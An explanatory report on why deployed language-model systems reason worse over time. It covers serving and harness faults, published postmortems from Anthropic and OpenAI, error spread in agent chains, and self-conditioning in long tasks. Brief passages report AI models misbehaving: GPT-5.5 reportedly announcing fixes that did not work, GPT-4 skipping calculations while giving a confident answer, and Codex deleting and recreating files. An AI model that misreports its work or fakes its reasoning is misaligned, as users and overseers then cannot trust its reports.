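# Declining reasoning quality in deployed language-model systems, and how errors spread through chains of agents

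## Why a system that passed its tests can get worse in use

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies build these models into products such as customer-service assistants, coding tools and research software. They usually run a release test before putting a new version into use. They give the system a set of tasks, score its answers, and release it if the score is high enough. The system can still reason worse some weeks later, even though nobody has retrained the model. For example, it may stop applying a condition halfway through a problem, or give an answer without working through the steps as it used to.

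In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They note that developers run most pre-release tests in controlled settings, which cannot account for what happens in real use. The same input can also produce different outputs at different times. They list detecting drift as an unsolved challenge and say best practice in this area is still at an early stage.

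### The layers of a deployed system

What people use is never the model alone. It is a stack, and two parties usually share control of it: a provider, which runs the model, and a deployer, which builds a product on top. (Sometimes one company is both.)

| Layer | What it contains | A change that can lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced | The provider puts a newer version behind the same name |
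| Serving software and hardware | The engine that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and the chips it runs on | The provider moves to a cheaper number format |
| Harness | Instructions, tools, memory handling, settings | The deployer rewrites the instructions |
| Retrieved data and memory | Documents, database records, notes from earlier sessions | A search index goes stale |
| User inputs | Requests and attached files | Users bring longer or harder tasks |

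The share of tasks a system gets right, $Q(w, s, h, d; x)$, depends on its weights $w$, serving layer $s$, harness $h$, retrieved data and memory $d$, and the mix of tasks $x$. A release test estimates $Q$ for one combination of these values, which is why Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, calls a benchmark score a point-in-time snapshot. Even if $w$ stays fixed, the other four can change. Li, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* about models that many companies host. They define the service a customer gets by eight items, including the model version and the time of measurement. Their data cover price, speed and compatibility more than the quality of answers, so evidence on quality has to come from elsewhere.

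Two services can run the same weights and still do the arithmetic differently. A serving engine may store intermediate values at a different precision from the software that trained the model, clip them at a different bound, or round in a different order (*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, 2026). *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) ran the same tests against 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and found that overall quality ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 on a 100-point scale. Six of the services ran 8-bit or "turbo" versions, and these averaged 5.5 points lower on a set of maths problems than the 13 that used a 16-bit format. Quick checks with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, showed no such gap, so a deployer relying on that kind of test would have missed the loss. The study compared hosts with one another and did not follow one host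 through a change of format, but a host that switched from 16-bit to one of these versions would presumably cause a similar loss for its customers, under an unchanged model name.

Misconfiguration can also make a system perform worse. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, investigated odd benchmark scores that users had reported from other companies' servers. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how randomly the system picks each token. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes hosts that cut replies short, and one case in which the reasoning-effort setting never reached the host, so all three effort levels performed alike.

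The harness, which Epoch AI calls a "scaffold", can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Some adjustments have no detectable effect. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions that spread could be chance.

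### Where drift comes from

Here, "drift" means any change over time in how a deployed system behaves, for better or worse. Decline is drift that lowers the share of tasks the system gets right. Four things can cause decline, and each calls for a different remedy.

The inputs may change after testing. Suppose a deployer tests a tax assistant on questions from salaried employees, and in spring self-employed people start using it with more complicated questions. The success rate falls even though every component works as it did at release. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, calls this data drift.

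The correct answer to a question may change. If Parliament raises an allowance on 1 January, an answer that was correct in December is now wrong. Engineers often call this concept drift. It is hard to catch because comparing today's outputs with last month's will show no difference. A fixed set of test questions will also miss it unless somebody keeps the answer key up to date.

The provider may change the model or the servers. Vinay calls a model update of this kind version drift. A previously stable workflow starts to produce a different format, style of reasoning or order of tool calls, even though the deployer has not changed any code. Vinay warns in particular of silent regression, where an update makes behaviour worse in untested situations while benchmark scores stay the same.

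The deployer may also change its own harness, often to save money or time. Teams trim the context, fall back on weaker models or reuse cached data. Some of these changes happen automatically. Pandey describes a decision system with a limit of 100 to 150 milliseconds per request. When load slowed its data services, a timeout made the system skip the step that added background information and send the request down a simpler path. Response times and error rates looked normal, but the decisions became more generic and were sometimes wrong. In another case, a profile service began timing out, and the software around it filled the gaps with cached or default values that had the right format but lacked critical fields. Pandey gives no measurements from these live systems (the paper's experiments use synthetic data), so the cases illustrate a mechanism but are little evidence of how common it is.

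Vinay also describes a category called behaviour drift, in which a prompt's output varies over time because of random sampling or undocumented internal changes. It is better to count only the undocumented changes as drift, because random sampling is noise that varies the answers from the first day.

### Abrupt changes that look like slow decay

A deployed model's weights do not wear out. Its performance can seem to decline gradually because of a few sudden changes, each affecting only some users. The table illustrates this with an invented system that gets 90% of its tasks right, assuming that the groups do not overlap.

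| Week | Change | Share of requests affected | Fall among those requests | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | – | 90% |
| 2 | Faulty servers in one region | 20% | 10 points | 88% |
| 4 | Memory bug in long sessions | 15% | 20 points | 85% |
| 6 | New instruction in one product | 50% | 4 points | 83% |

Each fall in the overall average is the share of requests affected multiplied by the fall within that share. In week 4, a 20-point fall in 15% of requests lowered the average by 3 points (0.15 × 20). Plotted by week, the average declines gradually from 90 to 83, but no user experienced a gradual decline. People with long sessions lost 20 points in a day. Fifteen per cent of requests lost nothing, and the users who made them will find the complaints puzzling. If engineers release each change to a few more users every day, the sudden drops become even harder to see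 in the average.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three separate product changes in the spring of 2026 together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule. A deployer who breaks average quality down by region, session length and product is much more likely to see separate, sudden drops instead of a gradual decline.

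### Drift without decline: ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known dispute over whether a model had got worse dates from July 2023. Many users were already convinced that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was declining. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley, seemed to confirm it. The paper compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on identical questions, which was possible because OpenAI offered dated snapshots of its models. One task asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version of GPT-4 got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* and many others repeated these figures.

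All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero, though neither can tell a prime from a composite number. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed this and also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. The transcripts also showed signs of guessing: a model would list the divisors it needed to try, then give an answer without dividing by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the apparent collapse was mostly a change in the default answer.

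They distinguished capability from behaviour, and that distinction has lasted better than the example. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt or other, while behaviour is what it does under the prompt it gets. Companies give a model its capabilities in a long, expensive first phase of training that they don't repeat for that model, then regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning. We would therefore expect behaviour to change a good deal while capability stays roughly the same.

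Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the paper that August and added composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the revised test fell from 84% to 51%, a much smaller drop than before but still substantial. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. The revised study included numbers such as 16450 and 9175, whose last digit shows that they are composite, and the March version identified both correctly by working through the steps. It seems that the March version was better on easy composites under that prompt, and that neither version was reliable on hard ones.

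Another task in the revised study gets closer to the cause. A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked 500 times how many happy numbers lay in some short interval, with and without an instruction to think step by step:

| GPT-4 snapshot | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 83.6% | 27.0% |
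| June 2023 | 35.2% | 32.0% |

Without the instruction, GPT-4 had, if anything, improved slightly, but asking for steps no longer helped. The average reply to the step-by-step prompt shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10 because the June version gave only the answer. These results don't show that GPT-4 could no longer do the sums. But a deployer whose product depended on the March prompt lost more than half its correct answers, and for that deployer this was a decline in the full sense. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that changed behaviour and lost capability can feel much the same to a user. In a talk that October, they still saw no evidence of lost capability, only that users now needed slightly different prompts to bring it out (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

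The results on code show that one change can be both a decline and an improvement. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10% in the June version. That version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which display well in a chat window but break a program. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, the share of correct solutions rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. Whether the June version worked better in practice therefore depended on whether the harness removed the marks before running the code.

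A measured change does not always show whether a system got worse. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of a set of opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1% in June, which is worse only if the deployer wanted it to give opinions.

### Agents, chains and handoffs

Formatting marks matter most when software processes the output, and increasingly that software is another model. An agent is a model in a harness that carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. In a chain of agents, one agent's output is another's input, and the point where it passes between them is called a handoff. Agents earlier in the chain are upstream, and later ones are downstream.

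A firm might produce market briefings with four agents. A researcher collects figures from the web. An analyst computes growth rates from them and draws conclusions. A writer turns the conclusions into a two-page draft, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. The work passes from one agent to the next three times before the review begins.

Suppose the researcher agent gets slightly worse and occasionally copies last year's revenue into this year's column. The analyst does the arithmetic correctly but gets the wrong growth rate because the revenue figure is wrong. The table looks normal, and the writer confidently explains the sudden stagnation. By the time the draft reaches review, this explanation makes the error look better founded than it did at the start. Pandey reports a similar failure in a live system that assessed clients. The first step matched a client to a near-duplicate record,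 the next fetched the wrong profile, and another applied risk rules to that profile. Every step passed its own checks, and the fault took several days to find.

Each of the four agents has its own stack of layers, and a prompt edit or server change in any agent's stack can cause a problem that may appear two handoffs later. A release test of the writer alone would not reveal it. The reviewer might catch the misplaced figure, but only if it receives the researcher's sources along with the finished draft or can look them up itself.

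## Three investigations of reported declines

Between September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published two investigations into complaints that its Claude models had got worse, and OpenAI published one into similar complaints about its own models. Each company investigated its own product using logs that outsiders could not see, so the dates and percentages below are the companies' own.

### Anthropic, August to September 2025

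Some users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were more frequent and persistent, and the company opened an investigation that found three separate faults, all in the serving layer. Anthropic described them in a postmortem on 17 September.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers reach it directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so a change that works on one can fail on another.

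The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for one of its models, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing these servers to run Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. After engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines on 29 August, many more short requests went to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests reached the wrong servers. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers.

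Users had very different experiences because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and 0.8% of all messages are misrouted. If the software routes every message independently, about 330 people get at least one bad reply, but fewer than ten get more than two. If it always sends follow-ups to the same server as the first message, eight people get 50 bad replies each and the other 992 get none. Anthropic's routing was between these extremes. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, its coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Customers who used the cloud services were largely unaffected. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service, and the misrouted share on Google's stayed below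 0.0004%.

A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. An optimisation meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September in Sonnet 4.

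The third fault also involved TPUs and took longer to understand. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software then draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, the software first ranks the tokens and keeps only as many as it needs to reach a combined probability of, typically, 99% or 99.9%. Engineers call this top-p sampling. The model is too large for one chip, so the software has to rank tokens whose probabilities sit on many different chips. That step went wrong as follows:

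1. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when they had set randomness to zero, a setting at which it should always choose that token. They added a workaround.
2. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model computes probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip) converts some operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Two operations could then disagree about which token came first, and the top token could vanish.
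3. On 26 August 2025 they released new sampling code that dealt with the rounding. They removed the workaround, believing that nothing needed it any more.
4. The workaround had been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software ranked tokens by an approximate method, which should make mistakes only among the least likely ones. With some batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token.

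A hypothetical example shows how rounding can remove the most likely token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4006, and the 16-bit format stores both as 0.4004. If one operation sets the selection threshold at the 32-bit maximum, 0.4012, and another compares the 16-bit values with that threshold, the most likely token is excluded because its stored value is below 0.4012.

The bug in the approximate method was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the pattern. It never reproduced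 the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Engineers then replaced the approximate ranking with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and first release to a small group of users all failed to catch the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final answer can miss a bad token halfway through. It also admits to relying too much on noisy evaluations. The small share of requests affected must also have played a part. If misrouting lowered the success rate by as much as 20 points among those requests, then at 0.8% of traffic the overall average would have fallen by 0.16 points, which no ordinary benchmark run could detect. A benchmark run on a test server that bypasses the live routing software cannot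 detect a routing fault of any size.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, highlighted this part of the postmortem and thought the company's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit". Symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

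*Model output quality* (2025), the running log on Anthropic's status page, shows how provisional the company's early findings were. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had found and resolved two separate bugs. On 12 September, it added that the second bug also affected Opus 3. The postmortem, published on 17 September, listed three bugs. In the log, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

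Besides the repairs, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that separate working from broken implementations more reliably. It committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they could catch problems like the routing error. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports while preserving their privacy, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

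### OpenAI's Codex, October 2025

OpenAI launched gpt-5-codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on 15 September 2025. Around then and over the following weeks, a growing number of people complained publicly that Codex was performing worse. OpenAI's staff saw no sign of this in their own use of the product or in its headline metrics, but the company assigned a group of engineers to spend a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes.

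Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, who leads Codex, published the results on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). The team found several small faults, together with changes in how people were using the product, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

Before testing anything, the team made the system easier to investigate. It rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a problem conversation to the machine that had handled it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It moved all OpenAI employees onto the same setup as outside customers. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on or off for particular users, and planned to remove another 80. Removing flags reduced the number of differences between users' systems that could explain a problem.

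One fault was in the hardware. OpenAI's engineers ran evaluations on each type of machine in use and found slightly worse performance on some older ones. They also trained statistical models to predict whether people kept using Codex from one hour to the next, based on the model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription. The results gave some support to the suspicion that hardware was affecting performance. Retention is a rough signal, since people stop working for many reasons, but it covers every user, including those who never complain. OpenAI took the older machines out of service.

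Compaction also reduced performance. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model write a summary, clears everything else and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used the feature. After several rounds, the model could be working from a summary of a summary. OpenAI changed the software to avoid this and added a warning advising users to keep conversations short and focused. Compaction could explain why users saw a decline that no software update had caused, because people whose sessions grew longer got worse results than they had in short ones.

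The team also found a subtle bug in constrained sampling, which Codex uses to restrict the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike any in the model's training data. In the published example, an English explanation of some code switches to Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and planned to release a fix within days.

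Two of the model's behaviors also caused problems. Codex edits files by writing a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. When a patch failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which is harmless unless it is interrupted between the two steps. The model also retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. This made Codex seem slower to users, although OpenAI measured faster response times overall.

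The hypotheses that failed take up a good part of the account:

| Suspected cause | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newer versions of the Codex program | Ran evaluations on versions from 0.40 to the latest | Equal performance, with about 10% fewer tokens after an improvement in 0.45 |
| Web search | Measured the effect of turning it on | No contribution to a decline |
| Changes to the prompt | Evaluated two months of changes | No contribution to a decline |
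| The interface that passes requests to the model | Reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the raw tokens across several months | Two extra line breaks around the list of tools, which the team judged harmless |
| Starting in the wrong folder | Checked how often this happened | No change |
| Uneven delays | Analysed response times from end to end | Up to 50 milliseconds extra per request |

Tibo gives no scores, sample sizes or margins of error. A finding of "no contribution" means that any loss was too small for the test to detect, and without the numbers an outsider cannot tell how small that is. Tibo also does not say when the hardware problem and the sampling bug began, so readers cannot check whether either coincided with the rise in complaints. OpenAI's continuous evaluations presumably missed the hardware problem because they did not compare every combination of cluster and machine.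 OpenAI added those comparisons during the investigation.

More people were also using Codex, more often and with more external tools. Codex performed better with simple setups in the company's evaluations, so some users may have got worse results after making their setups more complicated. OpenAI turned the temporary group into a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in practice.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

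Changes to the harness led to the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic reports that it quickly ruled out the serving layer, where all three of the 2025 faults had occurred.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. A message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, with a notice at startup and a selector on screen, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

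In this case the tests had detected a small loss, but the company underestimated how much its users would mind. An average over a test set may also have understated the loss for people with the hardest problems, who have the most to gain when the model thinks longer.

The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can later refer back to why it made an edit or used a tool. To make long conversations cheaper, Anthropic also caches a processed copy of the history. The system discards this copy after a period of inactivity, and a user who comes back has to wait and pay while the system processes the whole history again. Engineers therefore decided to shorten the history when a session had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then carry on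 as normal.

Instead it deleted the old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If a user took a long break after turn 10, the intended design would have left the model with its reasoning from turns 10 to 19 by turn 20, but the bug left only turn 19. The loss was worse if the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, because the software treated the message as a new turn and deleted reasoning from the current task. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had acted, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Changing the history every turn also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their usage allowance faster than expected.

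This bug got past human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only when someone returned to a session after an hour away, and few tests include such a long pause. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to notice. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. They later asked two of their own models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

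Anthropic made the third change on 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7. The new model tended to write at length, so the company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

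During the wider investigation, engineers used ablation, removing lines from the prompt one at a time and measuring the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. The company does not name the evaluation or say whether it means 3 percentage points. It attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes. A plausible explanation is that the model does some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls, so limiting that text also limits its reasoning. Anthropic says that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems.

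Anthropic tested this line for weeks before release without seeing a loss that a different evaluation showed. OpenAI's clean results on two months of Codex prompt changes, like those of any prompt test, are therefore only as reliable as the evaluations used.

Users were angry by the time Anthropic published its findings on 23 April. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users said that Anthropic's earlier responses had implied nothing was wrong, and one doubted that the company had fixed everything. InfoQ (2026) reported that one user thought it deceptive to publish benchmark scores obtained with one system prompt and then change the prompt without notice. Others had noticed Claude Code handing work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and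 they could tell when it did so only from detailed logs. Anthropic's account does not mention this, so it is unclear whether it contributed to the reported decline.

Anthropic announced more remedies this time. More of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and continue to test prompts line by line. It would give its automated code reviewer access to more of the company's code to improve its reviews. It would add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence. The company also opened an account on X to explain product decisions, and reset usage limits for all subscribers.

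### Where the faults lay and how long they lasted

| Fault | Layer | Dates | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Serving | 5 August to 4 September 2025 (full repair by 18 September) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude: corrupted tokens | Serving | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | No figure |
| Claude: faulty token ranking | Serving | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | No figure |
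| Codex: older machines | Serving | No dates | No figure |
| Codex: repeated compaction | Harness | No dates | A growing share of sessions |
| Codex: sampling bug | Serving | No dates | Under 0.25% of sessions |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | Harness | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Most users |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Harness | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour; no figure |
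| Claude Code: word limit | Harness | 16 to 20 April 2026 | No figure |

Neither company attributes any of these faults to a change in a model's weights. Most arose from attempts to make the system faster, cheaper or less wordy. If a deployer asks only whether the model has changed, the provider could therefore truthfully answer "no" even while quality is declining.

How long each fault lasted had little to do with how hard it was to detect. The lower effort setting lasted longest of the three Claude Code changes, although Anthropic knew about it from the first day. Weeks of testing had missed the word limit, but it lasted only four days because engineers happened to be examining the system prompt piece by piece.

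Anthropic's remedies from 2025 did not prevent the 2026 faults. Evaluations on production servers can catch a routing error, but they will miss a bug in Claude Code unless they also run through its public version, and for long enough to include an idle hour. OpenAI had moved its employees onto the same setup as its customers in October 2025. Anthropic promised a similar measure six months later, after finding that an internal experiment had helped hide a bug.

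Anthropic stated in both investigations that it never intentionally degrades its models, and in 2025 it specifically denied many users' suspicion that it lowered quality in response to demand or server load. The published evidence doesn't contradict the denial as it applies to the models. But with the change of 4 March, Anthropic deliberately accepted slightly lower quality from the product in return for speed. Its statement is therefore true in a narrower sense than most readers would probably assume.

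Both companies had an interest in presenting the problems as small, accidental and over. But their accounts include admissions they did not have to make, such as the failure to connect the complaints of 29 August with that day's change. Customers can also compare the exact dates with their own records. Outsiders cannot check whether a company left anything out. They have some evidence, including an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance, but it cannot show which server handled a request.

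### User complaints as evidence

In the first and third cases, users noticed a problem before the company did. In the second, users prompted an investigation that the company had no reason to start based on its own metrics. Anthropic says that people who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the 2026 faults.

Still, a wave of complaints does not prove a decline. Suppose a coding agent's success rate stays at 90%, and 100,000 people each give it 20 tasks a week. By chance alone, about 1,100 of them will see it fail six or more times each week. To them, the agent will seem to have become much worse, and a few hundred angry posts are enough to create a general impression of decline. People also give a tool harder work as they come to trust it, and once they have read that a model has got worse, they will look at its mistakes differently.

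We also can't estimate from these three cases how often complaints turn out to be right. Companies write postmortems when they find a problem, and the public seldom hears about investigations that find nothing, so the published cases overrepresent complaints that were right.

Some complaints are much more informative than others. Korean words in an English answer are an objective fault that a working system almost never produces, and both companies traced symptoms like this to a definite bug. Users who said Claude Code felt less intelligent in March 2026 were also right, but people say the same about systems that have not changed. A sudden rise in complaints is more useful than the number of complaints, particularly if engineers can match it to a release. A cluster of reports from one type of machine or one software version is also more useful, so OpenAI rebuilt its feedback command to record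 those details.

In May 2026, OpenAI partly confirmed complaints about GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026), Sottiaux wrote on X on 15 May that the Codex team was aware of reports of worse performance and was investigating. The next day he announced that the team had found and fixed two issues that "could explain" a degradation over roughly the previous 48 hours. Six hours later he declared the system stable. OpenAI did not disclose what the issues were or how many people they affected, and it published no postmortem. It did not confirm that the two issues had caused the complaints, and its statement covered only two days.

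Many complaints about GPT-5.5 do not fit those two days and give no date that anyone could check. On OpenAI's forum, the person who began the thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* said the model had stopped following instructions and was announcing fixes that did not work, but acknowledged having no solid evidence. Another contributor to the thread found it "a lot dumber" and said it spent 20 minutes on what had been a two-minute job. Someone else saw "no degradation at all" and was delighted with the speed. In a second thread, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one user reported that GPT-5.5 at its maximum reasoning setting ignored instructions that the older GPT-5.4 followed, while another had noticed no drop.

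We would expect contradictory reports like these if nothing had changed and people were reacting to ordinary variation. But Anthropic also received contradictory reports in August 2025, when sticky routing gave a minority of users a bad model and everyone else a good one. The disagreement therefore doesn't show whether anything changed. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is better evidence because the same person tried both models on the same kind of work, but it shows a difference between two models, not a change in one of them.

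The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is thinner. OpenAI released the model in September 2026, and early praise gave way to complaints within days. The main account is *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* ("OpenAI begins to fix GPT-6 Astra's loss of intelligence", 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. It reports that Chinese-language users fared worst, and that many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to a weaker model. It suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits as possible reasons, but gives no evidence for either. Its evidence of a repair is a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex apps, released on 15 September, which some users said had helped a little. The article quotes no statement from OpenAI that there had been a fault.

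快科技 also recommends a web page that claims to identify which GPT model is really answering. The user gives the model three random challenges and pastes in the replies. When asked for random numbers, each model tends to favour particular ones, and these preferences can help identify it. Testing for a switch to another model is reasonable, since whether one occurred is a factual matter and Anthropic's misrouting shows that requests can go to the wrong place by accident. But the article gives no error rate for the page, and even a perfect test would identify only the model. It would not have detected the problem for the Claude Code user whose session lost the model's reasoning after lunch, because that user was talking to the right model throughout.

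Complaints also depend on a person seeing the output. InfoQ quotes a commenter who pointed out that someone working interactively notices a drop in quality and can correct course, but who worried about automated workflows, where nobody is watching. In a chain of agents, the first reader of a bad answer is usually another agent, which will not submit feedback.

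## Decline within one long task

An agent can get worse during a single task while its weights, servers and instructions all stay the same. What changes is the text it works from. A language model keeps no memory between replies, so the harness sends it the conversation again each time. If $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ is the model's reply, the model answers turn $t$ from the context

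$$C_t = (u_1, r_1, u_2, r_2, \dots, r_{t-1}, u_t).$$

The model's own replies are part of that context, and nothing in the text marks which ones are wrong. A release test made up of short tasks will not reveal the effect, because each task contains too little history.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent can fail a long task without getting worse as it goes. If it gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, it completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error, even though it is as accurate on the last step as on the first. Its performance declines only if $p$ falls during the task.

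Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy falls during a long task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a job that was easy at each step. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and added that word's number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one error did not lower every later score. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

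Length alone could have caused this decline. To check, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect when the history had no errors. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, including in large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and another wrong sum is a likely continuation after many wrong sums.

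Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. The extra text filled the Gemma models' context window, and the Qwen3 models often made new mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but that works only for tasks that don't require older turns.

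Adding numbers is very different from real agent work. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because the problem is too hard for it.

### Answering before all the facts are in

In ordinary conversations, the first wrong reply often comes from answering too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction and split each instruction into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants to know how long it will take to have 60. Only the last piece mentions that two melt every 15 minutes, so a model that answers earlier will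 give three hours instead of the correct five.

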